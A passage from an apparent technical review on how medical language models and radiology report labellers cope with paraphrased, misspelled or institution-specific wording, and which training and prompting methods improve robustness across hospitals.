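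Suppressing the feature cut flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, which means about 212 fewer questions with contradictory answers and about 57 more wrong answers. Setting an equally active but unrelated feature to zero changed almost nothing, with a flip rate of 15.4%. On the Valencia X-rays, suppressing the first feature reduced the flip rate by less, from 42.4% to 33.8%. Compared with the final benchmark, the Boston test used more questions and the Valencia test probably used a different set of paraphrases, so the doubt about unfiltered paraphrases applies to both.

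Rewriting the questions worked less well than expected. With randomness turned off, a model should give the same answer whenever it receives the same image and sentence, so putting all versions of a question into one template should eliminate flips. The likely cause is the rewriting program, which used a dictionary of 14 findings and their synonyms and left 12% of questions unchanged because it recognised no finding in them. If it missed the finding in even one version of a question, the model still received two different sentences. This remedy for unfamiliar wording therefore depended on another phrase list, with the same gaps as the lists in older report labellers.

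### Rewording the instructions

A language model receives a developer's instructions as well as clinicians' words. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing these instructions affects the diagnosis. They gave four models brain MRI scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain) and half with a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. Laboratory tests on tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models could also answer "unsure".

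Each patient had two kinds of scan, one with a contrast agent (T1CE) and one that highlights water in tissue (T2). Rephrasing the instructions changed between 3.3% and 27.8% of the diagnoses, depending on the model and the scan. Naming metastasis before glioblastoma in the list of options, which introduced no new words, changed between 5.6% and 67.8% of them.

MedGemma-27B, the only one of the four models built for medicine, changed its diagnosis most often in both tests. Its 67.8% rate on T2 scans is about what random guessing among three answers would give. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 5.6% and 11.1% in both tests. Small differences between models mean little, because the team tried only one rephrasing and, with 90 patients, each changed diagnosis moves a rate by about a percentage point.

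Accuracy can stay almost the same when some diagnoses change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Across the two text tests on T1CE scans, MedGemma-27B changed 69 diagnoses. Based on calculations from the published percentages, 25 went from right to wrong, 28 from wrong to right, and 16 to "unsure". A developer who compared only the accuracy before and after would have missed most of these changes.

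Khoramfar and colleagues also reversed the order of the scan images, which changed 5.6% to 48.9% of diagnoses, so part of this instability is unrelated to language. When they removed every image that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, MedGemma-27B still named a tumour type for 76.1% of patients on T1CE scans, while Qwen3-VL-32B did so for only 1.1% on T2 scans. Like the blank-image test, this test measures how often a model answers without evidence.

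### Typing errors and misheard words

Spelling errors are common enough in medical records to need separate testing. *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, a study of the risks of language models in medicine, cites an estimated rate of up to 7%. Results from the controlled tests differ on how much harm these errors do, partly because the tests measure different things.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied patient messages, not radiology reports. They altered roughly 200 messages in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. Because the models' answers varied by chance, the team also submitted the original messages repeatedly and counted only the extra changes. With typing errors, advice on whether the patient could manage at home changed 7.0 percentage points more often than by chance alone. The increase was 6.4 points with extra spaces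 and 6.0 with all-lower-case text.

The largest effect, 12.9 points, came from "colorful" language. A small model, Llama-3-8B, added exclamations and words such as "really" and "very" to the messages. A patient who is "very tired" may be sicker than one who is "tired", so some of these edits could have changed the medical content. Fixed rules produced the typing errors, spaces and changes of case, so those results are easier to interpret.

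The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 case descriptions, where accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of change. Adding exclamation marks, using capital letters and swapping the patient's gender all lowered accuracy about as much as typing errors did. Edits this different would not usually have such similar effects, so something shared by all the altered versions, like the way the team processed or scored them, may have contributed.

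Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found less harm. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an encoder trained on medical text, on three tasks: identifying the emotion in tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about medical notes. They added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or deleted words. Of 270 results, 151 improved or fell by less than 5%, 104 fell by 5% to 50%, and 15 fell by more than half. Typing errors did the least damage and deletions the most, as expected, since deleting words removes information.

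The 270 results are less independent than they look, because they come from 72 experiments, each scored in three or four ways. The experiments tested three kinds of change at three levels, across eight combinations of model and task. Average scores can also stay steady while individual answers change in both directions, as they did with the brain scans, so this study doesn't contradict the one on patient messages.

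The sound-alike test only loosely imitates dictation. The program took the first match from an online dictionary, turning "did" into "deed" and "in" into "inn". Speech recognition software normally chooses words that fit the sentence, so its mistakes are harder to notice. The typing errors were also unrealistic, because even the mildest level altered 10% of the characters.

Another model could check for such errors before a labeller processes the report. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) tested models trained for this purpose. Among 50 cases of each kind, at least one radiologist confirmed 48 of the transcription errors, 38 of the left/right errors and 31 of the negation errors. The models were thus weakest on negation errors, where a missing or extra "no" reverses the meaning of the sentence. General models given only instructions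 may help even less, judging by the title of *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*.

### Do people change their answers too?

Doctors also react to style, so a change in a model's answer is more worrying if a doctor's answer would have stayed the same. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 versions of patient cases to four models and 36 medical students. No student saw two versions of the same case. They concluded that changes in gender and writing style affected the models more than the students, while summaries written by a language model affected the students more.

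The first conclusion depends on an unsuitable measure. The team used *mutual information*, which describes how much knowing the answer to the original version helps predict the answer to the altered one. It can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it for the same 2 patients in 100 before and after rewording is perfectly consistent, but its mutual information is only 0.10. People who recommend it half the time and change one answer in five would score 0.19, which makes them look about twice as stable as the model. A better test would compare flip rates and include some patients for whom each answer is clearly right.

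### When the answer should change

A program can also fail by giving the same answer to texts that mean different things. To test for this, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, built a dictionary of 247 terms, checked by a radiologist, with replacements that change a report's meaning, such as "severe" for "mild". Six language models summarised 300 CT and MRI impressions for patients, before and after the edits. With two styles of instruction and five levels of editing, this gave 18,000 comparisons, which GPT-5 judged.

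In one example, the original impression describes mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with "no evidence" of inflammation. The edited version changes "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". A good patient summary should include both changes, and this one did.

GPT-5-mini, the best of the six at preserving facts, reflected all the substitutions in about 39% of its summaries, some of them in about 43%, and none in the remaining 18%. Some edited reports had up to 16 substitutions, so a partial result is less alarming than it sounds. The kinds of word that it missed are more informative:

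| Kind of word replaced | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Degree of certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

About half of GPT-5-mini's summaries (24 of 46) omitted a change to the word "suspicious". The models usually kept the name of the disease but more often dropped the words for its location, its severity or the radiologist's confidence.

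These miss rates may be too high. To count misses, a program searched the judge's list of differences for each replaced term, allowing only for plurals and similar variants. If the summary and the judge both put a technical term into plain language, the program could have recorded a miss. The team also deliberately included implausible swaps, such as "atelectasis" for "embolus", so some edited sentences were ones no radiologist would write.

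After substitutions, 28% to 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries also included something absent from the report. The team classified 100 of these additions by hand, and 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report didn't support. Two radiologists who rated 105 summaries agreed with each other only modestly (F1 of 0.53), and the ratings from GPT-5, the judge, matched theirs about as well (0.55 and 0.56). GPT-5 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a radiologist, though radiologists often disagree with each other on this task.

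### Do machine-written paraphrases resemble clinicians' wording?

Most of these tests use programs to produce the unfamiliar wording, and earlier attempts show what can go wrong. *CheXbert* reworded report sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back. Some results were natural, such as "surgical clips are visible in the left cervical area" for clips "seen within the left neck", but others were not. "Cutaneous staples" became "skin clamps", "chest" became "breast", and "atelectasis" became "ateltasia", which isn't a word. Testing a model on "ateltasia" measures how it handles something that a radiologist is unlikely to type.

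GPT-4 writes much better English than that, but its paraphrases may be too tidy. Those in *PSF-Med* vary synonyms, grammar, scope and level of detail, but the paper's list of methods doesn't include abbreviations, typing errors or shorthand such as "(–) PTX". The filter used to check that meanings matched may also have removed some of the hardest wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan required the numerical representations of the two questions to be close, and they acknowledge that a stricter limit would exclude more of the cases where models fail. Unusual wording from a clinician could therefore cause more flips than the benchmark suggests.

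It could also cause fewer flips. A flip rate weights every paraphrase equally, but clinicians probably use a few phrasings most of the time. If GPT-4 wrote "Can cardiomegaly be identified?" and nobody in a hospital ever asks it that way, flips on that question are irrelevant to that hospital's risk.

Researchers could settle this by having clinicians write the paraphrases. For example, 20 radiologists and referring doctors could each look at the same 100 cases and type a question or comment about one specified finding in their usual style, without seeing anyone else's wording. GPT-4 would write an equal number. Other radiologists, not told who or what wrote each version, would remove any that changed the meaning. The researchers would then compare flip rates for the two sets. If the rates were similar and the same kinds of phrase caused the flips, machine-written paraphrases would be a cheap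 and adequate substitute. If the clinicians' versions caused more flips, the difference would show how much the existing benchmarks underestimate the flip rate.

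## Which training methods make models more robust?

*Generalizing through Forgetting* (Zhou, Lybarger and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *domain generalisation*, which uses no text from the place where the model will run, from *domain adaptation*, which uses some. A company that sells a report labeller to many hospitals needs generalisation, because it has to train the labeller without seeing most of their reports. A hospital that trains a labeller for itself can use adaptation. The distinction matters for judging results, because a model that has learned one hospital's shorthand may do no better at the next hospital.

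### Labelled reports from many hospitals

The most direct way to help a model generalise is to train it on labelled reports from many hospitals, because a phrase that is rare at one may be common at another. If a stock phrase happens to accompany normal reports at one hospital, it also becomes a less reliable clue once the training data include hospitals that don't use it that way.

One classifier for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) used reports from more than 2,000 hospital sites and 500 radiologists. Its AUC was 0.995 on reports of chest angiography, the usual scan for such clots, and 0.994 on reports of other scans. Its developers suggest that it could work at new sites without significant loss of performance, but scores pooled over many sites can't establish that. They would need to test it on whole hospitals left out of training. The reports also probably contain closer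 to 500 writing styles than 2,000, since radiologists write them. And pulmonary embolism is fairly easy to classify because it has one usual name and a yes-or-no answer.

Adding more training text from the same source is a poor substitute for adding text from different sources. Wu and colleagues trained their negation classifier on growing shares of i2b2, the collection made up mostly of discharge summaries. F1 on i2b2's own test notes was still rising slowly when they had used all the training data. On the other two collections, F1 levelled off after about 20% of the i2b2 training data.

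Khambete and colleagues trained encoders to judge whether a patient had a given disease, using sentences from one, two or three medical specialties at a Boston hospital. They kept the amount of training data roughly constant, at 631 to 783 sentences. On every test set, the average AUC rose with the number of specialties in training. Part of that rise is automatic, because models trained on all three specialties were never tested on an unfamiliar one. A fair test would compare models trained on one specialty with models trained on two, using a specialty that neither group had seen. The published averages mix such tests with tests on familiar specialties. The seven-hospital pathology study by Santus and colleagues is better evidence, because it found a gain at hospitals kept out of training.

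The main difficulty is getting several hospitals to release reports and getting annotators to apply the same labelling rules to all of them. If the rules vary, the model learns conflicting rules along with the extra vocabulary.

### Pretraining on radiology reports

Hospitals have millions of reports but labels for very few. Further pretraining uses the unlabelled reports by hiding some words in each one and training an existing encoder to predict them. To fill the gap in "no pleural ____ or pneumothorax", the encoder has to learn which words radiologists use there. This extends the benefit of ordinary pretraining, described earlier, to phrases that are common in radiology but rare in general text.

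RadBERT is a family of encoders pretrained this way on up to 4.42 million reports from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its developers tested it on sorting sentences from a public collection of chest X-ray reports into normal and abnormal. With all 12,458 labelled training sentences, every model had an F1 above 95, including those without the radiology pretraining. With a tenth of the labels or fewer, the RadBERT versions were significantly better than the other models. With 5% of the labels, about 620 sentences, one RadBERT version did as well as BioBERT, an encoder pretrained on medical papers, did with all of them.

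The X-ray sentences came from outside Veterans Affairs, so what RadBERT had learned did carry over to reports from elsewhere. But the labelled training sentences and the test sentences came from the same collection. The result therefore shows that RadBERT reduced the need for labels, but leaves open whether a finished classifier would work well at a hospital that supplied no labelled sentences. Pretraining on more text didn't always help. On the task of assigning diagnostic codes, versions pretrained on 4.42 million reports did no better on average than those pretrained on 2.16 million.

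A hospital can also continue pretraining a model on its own archive, a form of domain adaptation. In *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, models first practised filling in missing words in unlabelled reports from King's College Hospital in London, with 25–35% of the words hidden. They then learned to tell normal from abnormal reports using 2,179 labelled examples. The pretraining stage needs computing time and access to the archive, but no annotators.

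### Hiding the most common words

Zhou, Lybarger and colleagues tested two methods, *dynamic masking* and further pretraining on another institution's text. The task was finding symptoms in clinical notes, not radiology reports. The researchers trained one set of models on 1,028 notes from COVID-era outpatients and another on 245 notes about people later diagnosed with lung or ovarian cancer. These labelled notes came from the University of Washington Medical Center. The 200 test notes came from the Seattle Cancer Care Alliance and were about patients with prostate cancer or lymphoma.

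Masking is meant to stop a model from relying on specific words instead of context. If "cough" is nearly always a symptom in the training notes, a model can learn the word and ignore the sentence around it, which doesn't help when another hospital uses a different word. Zhou and colleagues hid the most frequent one-word symptoms 80% of the time during training, choosing different occurrences on each pass through the data. Given "Patient reports ____ for two days", the model has to infer from the context that the gap holds a symptom.

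Zhou (2026), in *Extracting Clinical Information from Unstructured EHRs using Language Models*, a dissertation that includes this work, gives these F1 scores for finding symptoms in the Seattle Cancer Care Alliance notes:

| Training method | Trained on COVID notes | Trained on cancer notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.2 | 79.2 |
| With masking | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| With further pretraining | 78.6 | 79.3 |
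| With both | 79.9 | 79.1 |

On the COVID notes, each method gave a small but statistically significant gain, and using both gave a larger one. Together they raised recall from 67.5% to 72.6%, finding about 290 more of the 5,629 symptoms, but lowered precision from 90.1% to 88.9%. On the cancer notes, pretraining made almost no difference to this score, and masking alone significantly lowered it.

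The dissertation attributes the gain from masking to some symptom words that often appeared in the COVID notes without counting as symptoms there. The ordinary model had learned to ignore these words, and masking weakened that tendency. The cancer notes had fewer such words and were closer to the test notes, so their symptom words were presumably good evidence, which masking hid. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The COVID set also had more than two and a half times as many labelled symptoms, and Zhou acknowledges that the amount of data and the consistency of the annotation could matter too.

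Masking takes little work, since it needs a word list and no new labels. But a developer without labelled text from the new hospital can't tell in advance whether it will help or hurt. It would also need changing for a report labeller, which has to identify which finding the radiologist named, whereas the symptom model only had to recognise that a word was a symptom. With the finding masked, "Small left apical ____" still suggests a pneumothorax, but "There is a ____ on the left" could refer to almost any finding.

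Zhou and colleagues added unlabelled notes from the test institution to the pretraining text, but this didn't help. Perhaps the nearly 400,000 other notes already covered most of the language. A hospital can't assume that pretraining on its own archive will help.

### Breaking a task into simpler steps

Another approach changes how the model gives its answer. Zhou, Yetisgen and Ostendorf (2023), in *Building blocks for complex tasks*, worked on radiology reports, with the aim of finding each abnormality and its location in the body. They split the job into three steps:

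1. Find the word that names an abnormality or a reason for the scan, such as "density", and classify it.
2. Find the words that give its location, such as "left lobe of the liver".
3. Assign that location to one of 16 body regions and one of 72 finer categories.

Researchers trained separate models on about 140 CT, MRI or PET reports each (PET is a scan that shows tissue activity, often used for cancer) and tested all of them on 40 PET reports. For each step, a language model called T5 received a sentence, a question and the possible answers in words, then wrote out its answer. The comparison system, an encoder with a classification layer, learned each category only from its labelled examples, which is a handicap when the mix of categories differs between training and testing. In the MRI reports, 62% of locations were in the nervous system, so the encoder had few examples of livers or lungs.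 T5 could also draw on the meaning of the category names.

The table gives F1 for the body region, with PET reports as the test in every column.

| System | Trained on PET | Trained on CT | Trained on MRI | Average passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 61.9 | 53.2 | 34.7 | – |
| T5, three steps | 64.7 | 55.8 | 48.6 | 2.5 |
| T5, two steps | 64.9 | 54.8 | 47.1 | 1.7 |
| T5, one step | 63.3 | 50.8 | 44.9 | 1 |
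| T5, one step with named subtasks | 63.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 1 |

T5 was only slightly ahead on familiar PET reports, but it was ahead by 10 to 14 points after training on MRI. Finding the abnormality was much less of a problem, and the encoder's score fell only from 82.4 to 75.6. The two kinds of model also had different pretraining, so the output format may not account for all of T5's lead.

Asking for everything in one step is faster, but the model can learn patterns that hold only in the training reports. When an MRI sentence mentioned several locations, they belonged to different body regions 12% of the time, compared with 55% in the PET test reports. The plain one-step model trained on MRI gave different regions in 29% of such sentences. The last version in the table, which names each subtask as it answers and also practises the subtasks separately during training, gave different regions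 in 46%. The separate practice was necessary, because naming the subtasks without it lowered the body-region score from 44.9 to 38.6.

Zhou and colleagues also tried giving the model a similar sentence from a set of 50,000 unlabelled PET sentences when it assigned a location. After MRI training, this raised the body-region score from 50.8 to 53.8 in a two-pass version of the system. The method requires collecting local text, but not labelling it or retraining the model. With every kind of context they tried, including neighbouring sentences and headings, the system used 450 tokens per sentence, compared with 245 for the one-step model with named subtasks.

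These scores are limited evidence of how the models would perform at an unseen hospital. The test switched from one type of scan to another, which changes the anatomy as much as the style. The team also used 20 labelled PET reports to choose which saved version of each model to keep. A developer with nothing from the new source couldn't do this, and would probably get somewhat lower scores.

### Rewriting reports, or labelling more real ones

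A model that fails on reworded reports can be trained on them. A program can paraphrase each labelled report, or translate it into another language and back, and keep the original label, so that one annotation covers several wordings. CheXbert used back-translation, but it also used silver labels and radiologists' labels, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the rewording.

Training on paraphrases works only if the original label is still correct after the rewrite. For example, changing "cannot be excluded" to "is possible" may keep the label correct under one labelling scheme but not under another. The method also adds only the variety that the rewriting program can produce, which may not include shorthand.

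Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, tested a more extreme version of the idea by replacing real reports with machine-written ones. The task was to determine from a head CT report whether bleeding inside the skull was acute, subacute, chronic or mixed. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, on 2,000 reports from one of two sources. One source was real reports labelled by GPT-4o, an example of *distillation*, which means training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The other was reports that GPT-4o wrote itself, using three real ones as examples each time. The team also compared having the model answer in text with having it answer through a classification layer.

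| Model | Average F1 | Reports with every label right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training | 0.850 | 86 |
| Gemma, no training | 0.667 | 66 |
| Gemma, real reports, text answers | 0.845 | 85 |
| Gemma, real reports, classification layer | 0.792 | 75 |
| Gemma, written reports, text answers | 0.645 | 58 |
| Gemma, written reports, classification layer | 0.635 | 54 |

The best student model matched its teacher, but training on reports written by GPT-4o did not help at any of the five training sizes. One possible reason is that language models under-represent unusual wording when they write, so the student never learns it. Mansuri and colleagues raise this only as a hypothesis, and their results don't particularly support it, because the models trained on GPT-4o's reports did worse on more than just the rare categories. Mixing paraphrases into a set of real reports might still work,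 but they didn't test that.

The best student's gain in average F1 is less precise than it looks, because the average gives all four categories equal weight and only five test reports described subacute bleeding. Going by the published scores, about three quarters of the 0.178 gain over untrained Gemma came from those five reports. The last column is a steadier measure, and it shows that the student got 19 more reports completely right. All 100 test reports came from one institution, so even this recent comparison did not test the models on an unseen hospital.

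Distillation is cheap. Labelling the 2,000 reports cost about $5 and the final training run about $1, compared with $33 for having GPT-4o write 2,000 reports. The student model costs roughly $0.00016 per report to run, against $0.0024 for GPT-4o. These estimates exclude the time radiologists spent labelling 200 reports for choosing and testing the models.

### What a student can lose

A student model gets its teacher's answers on only one set of reports, and these capture much less than the teacher can do. If one report in 400 contains "(–) PTX", a training set of 2,000 reports has about five examples. If the teacher gets two of them wrong, the student learns from three right answers and two wrong ones. The teacher may still interpret the shorthand correctly most of the time, because it was trained on far more text with similar notation. Something like this may explain BERT's large loss on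 telegraphic denials in the Taiwanese study.

Mansuri and colleagues balanced their training set at 500 reports per category. This helps a model with rare findings, but not with rare ways of describing common ones. To address those, a developer would have to search the archive for unusual wording and add more reports that use it to the training set, ideally with labels checked by a person.

Like other models trained on silver labels, the student reproduces its teacher's errors. The teacher, GPT-4o, had an F1 of only 0.480 for chronic bleeding, mostly because it confused old blood with other dark areas on the scan, such as old strokes. The best student scored 0.462. Further training against the same labels, as in ChestPheNoT's reinforcement-learning stage, is unlikely to fix such errors.

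### Labels from the new hospital

The choice of training method is easier for a hospital that can label some of its own reports, because Wu and colleagues concluded that annotating local text was the surest way to good performance on negation. They describe this as optimising for one collection rather than generalising. The hospital can't fairly test a model on the reports used to train it, so it also needs to label a second batch for testing.

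*Information extraction from German radiological reports for general clinical text* argues that fine-tuning a model from a different clinical field is still worthwhile, especially when labelled examples are few. The researchers took a model trained on CT reports and continued training it on MRI head reports. To reduce labelling work, they used *active learning*, in which the current model helps pick the reports that people label next. If no annotators are available, rules can supply silver labels for local text. *Ontology-driven and weakly supervised rare disease identification from clinical notes* tried such retraining on US radiology reports and on brain imaging reports from NHS Tayside in Scotland. A model trained this way may copy gaps in the rules, as described earlier.

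With both a large outside collection and a small local one, a developer has to decide how to combine them. Simply pooling them lets the outside reports swamp the local ones. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed duplicating the features. If $x$ is the list of numbers that describes a text, the classifier receives a longer list:

$$\Phi^{A}(x) = \langle x, x, 0 \rangle, \qquad \Phi^{B}(x) = \langle x, 0, x \rangle$$

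Each word has three copies. The first is shared, the second is active only for texts from source A, and the third only for texts from source B. A word's total weight at a hospital is then its shared weight plus its local weight, as *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) sets out.

To extend the invented pneumothorax classifier, suppose radiologists at hospital A begin every line of a list with a dash, so "- pneumothorax" reports a pneumothorax. At hospital B the dash denies it. Fitting both hospitals might require these totals:

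| Feature | Shared weight | A's weight | B's weight | Total at A | Total at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumothorax | +2 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| dash | −2 | +2 | −4 | 0 | −6 |

Training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours sharing weights where the hospitals agree. Two separate weights of 3 for "pneumothorax" would give a penalty of 9 + 9 = 18, but a shared weight of 2 plus a weight of 1 for each hospital gives only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. With the bias of −1, "- pneumothorax" scores +2 at A and raises an alarm, while at B it scores −4 and doesn't. A third hospital has no weights of its own, so only the shared ones apply there, including a weight of −2 for the dash, which is wrong for both A and B. The method therefore adapts a model to hospitals that supply labels, but doesn't guarantee that it will work at others.

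In one test, Daumé trained taggers to label parts of speech in medical abstracts, using about 950,000 labelled words of newspaper text and 11,000 from the abstracts. Training on the newspaper text alone gave an error rate of 12.0%, training on the abstracts alone gave 4.2%, and pooling the two gave 5.4%. Daumé's method of duplicating the features gave 3.6%. But the method did poorly on eight sections of a general English collection, where the outside text was so similar to the local text that training on it alone beat training on the small local set.

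Plain duplication is also less effective when the sources represent their data differently, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019). The vocabularies of ultrasound and MRI reports, for example, overlap only partly (Tariq, Kallas and colleagues, *Transfer language space with similar domain adaptation*, 2022). If only hospital B writes "collapsed lung", a word-based classifier has to learn the phrase from B's labels, however many reports hospital A provides.

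On clinical negation, Wu and colleagues got only small gains from duplicating the features across their four collections. Compared with training on local data alone, F1 rose from 93.6 to 93.9 on i2b2 and from 73.6 to 73.9 on MiPACQ. Even the larger rise on SHARP, shown earlier, wasn't statistically significant. But all three collections already had a fair amount of local training data, and Daumé recommends the method only when there is just enough local data for a model trained on it to do slightly better than one trained only on data from elsewhere. A hospital would have to train both models and compare them on labelled reports not used to train either one to find out whether it is in that position.

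## Do large language models or standardised text remove the problem?

A hospital that doesn't want to retrain a model whenever new wording appears can instead use a large language model, whose training text contains far more ways of describing a finding than any set of labelled reports. It can also make the text more uniform, either by having radiologists write in a standard way or by using a program to rewrite their reports. Neither option removes the problem, but a large language model can reduce it considerably on some tasks.

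### Explaining local wording in the prompt

A language model can learn a local convention from one sentence in its prompt, such as "in our reports, a dash before a finding means it is absent". GPT-5.3 Chat found nearly all the telegraphic denials in the Taiwanese reports when its prompt included ten examples.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024) measured what such explanations add in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations*. Their labeller, MAPLEZ, prompts a 70-billion-parameter model based on the now-old Llama 2 with a series of short questions about each finding. One version of the prompts used only a simple name for each finding, and the other added synonyms and subtypes based on the Stanford labeller's rules. The table gives F1 for detecting a finding in 200 NIH reports and 350 from Boston.

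| Finding | NIH, name only | NIH, with synonyms | Boston, name only | Boston, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.604 | 0.951 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.833 | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.524 | 0.688 | 0.815 | 0.839 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.962 |
| Atelectasis | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.929 | 0.881 | not given | not given |

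The largest gain was for consolidation at NIH, where the four competing programs scored only 0.479 to 0.611. They did much better on consolidation in Boston, so the NIH reports probably describe it in terms that those programs don't count as consolidation. The difference could be in wording or in labelling rules. The same team wrote both the synonyms and the correct answers, and had also tuned its prompts on 100 other NIH reports. Synonyms didn't help with pneumothorax, though the test had only 26 cases.

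The model still missed some wording that wasn't in the prompt. When the team reviewed 20 mistakes about edema, they found that it had missed "vascular congestion" and "vascular engorgement". They suggest adding such phrases, which would make the prompt more like the phrase lists of older labellers. However, a gap in the prompt does less harm than a gap in a phrase list. Even with only names in the prompt, the model averaged 0.922 in Boston, compared with 0.860 for the Stanford labeller.

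Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues think the model failed to recognise some synonyms because they limited most of its answers to about four tokens to save computing time. A newer model that reasons before it answers might need fewer hints, but they didn't test one.

Prompts are also easy to adapt. The team replaced the list of findings, changed the name of the scan and ran the otherwise unchanged prompts on about 40 reports each from CT, MRI and PET. Without any tuning of the new names, F1 was 0.887 for CT, 0.884 for MRI and 0.827 for PET.

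### One prompt at six hospitals

*Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025) tested whether a single prompt works at several hospitals. Six US institutions each collected 500 reports, 100 for each of five diagnoses: liver metastases, bleeding around the brain, pneumonia, a fractured neck vertebra and growth of a glioma (a brain tumour). Each site ran the same script on its own computers and compared the answers with labels from local investigators.

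One site compared eight models, and the best was about 95% accurate, according to Klenske's coverage of the study for the Radiological Society of North America. Ridley, in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*, notes that the site was the Mayo Clinic, where the researchers had also developed the prompt, so the 95% doesn't measure accuracy at other sites. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation* (Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract from the same project, gives average accuracies for other sites.

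| Hospital | Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.936 and 0.904 (listed twice) |
| Massachusetts General | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.932 |
| University of California, San Francisco | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.910 |
| University of California, San Francisco | GPT-4o | 0.926 |
| University of California, San Francisco | Llama 3 | 0.844 |
| Emory | Llama 3 70B | 0.657 |

Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied by less than three points between hospitals if the higher Mayo figure is the right comparison, but the two Mayo figures differ from each other by more than that. Such small variation between hospitals is encouraging because local investigators set the correct answers at each site, which could have added further differences.

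Emory's result is much worse, but wording may not be the cause. Emory used an older model, though Llama 3 did far better in San Francisco. The script also counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, even a long explanation that reached the right conclusion. At Mayo, a small Llama model scored 0.04 on one diagnosis. Guessing would have scored far higher with only two or three possible answers, so the cause was more likely a formatting fault than a failure to interpret the reports. Formatting faults could also have lowered Emory's score.

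Changing the prompt can also affect accuracy on individual diagnoses much more than it affects the average. Massachusetts General tested a second configuration labelled "simple", presumably a shorter prompt. Average accuracy fell only from 0.932 to 0.912, but accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 on one diagnosis and fell from 0.97 to 0.66 on another.

Klenske reports that accuracy depended on how well structured the reports were, and that pneumonia was harder because free-text reports were ambiguous about it. A chest X-ray often shows an opacity that could be pneumonia or something else. The radiologist may leave the diagnosis to the treating doctor, in which case the report has no conclusion for even a better language model to extract.

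### Checking reports at a second hospital

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) compares two hospitals on a larger scale. The models had to find five kinds of error, such as "left" for "right" or a conclusion that contradicts the findings. The researchers tested Qwen3, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 10,000 reports and chose Qwen3 as the most accurate. They then ran it on 95,582 reports from the first hospital and 44,839 from the second. The same two radiologists labelled both sets under the same rules.

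Balanced accuracy, which averages recall over the categories, fell from 0.98 to 0.94, while average F1 fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. The drop in balanced accuracy is more serious than it looks because one of the six categories is "no error", which Qwen3 nearly always got right. If its recall for that category was 1.00 at both hospitals, average recall for the five kinds of error fell from about 0.98 to 0.93, and the share of errors it missed or miscategorised rose from roughly 2% to 7%.

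At the second hospital, the average F1 was 0.97 for chest reports but 0.84 for spine reports. The researchers attribute the lower spine score to complex descriptions and many synonyms, such as "osteophyte" and "spur" for a bony outgrowth. They didn't test this, and synonyms changed the fewest answers in *PSF-Med*. Spine reports may instead give a program more to cross-check, since they often describe wear at several levels of the spine.

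Both hospitals belong to Kunming Medical University in China, and all the reports are in Chinese. The hospitals' house styles may be more alike than those of unrelated hospitals, so the loss could be larger elsewhere.

Other models did much worse on a related test. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, radiologists inserted one error into each of 1,024 reports. With basic instructions and no examples, GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 70B detected 54.0%. Both were worst at detecting physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, and GPT-4.1 missed more than half of these. Evidently, these models often miss a strange word in an otherwise normal sentence.

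The two studies differ in their models, prompts and types of error, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. The second study also included no error-free reports. A program that answered "error" every time would have had a perfect detection score, so the figures are weak evidence of how useful either model would be in a hospital.

### Urgent findings and chest X-ray labels

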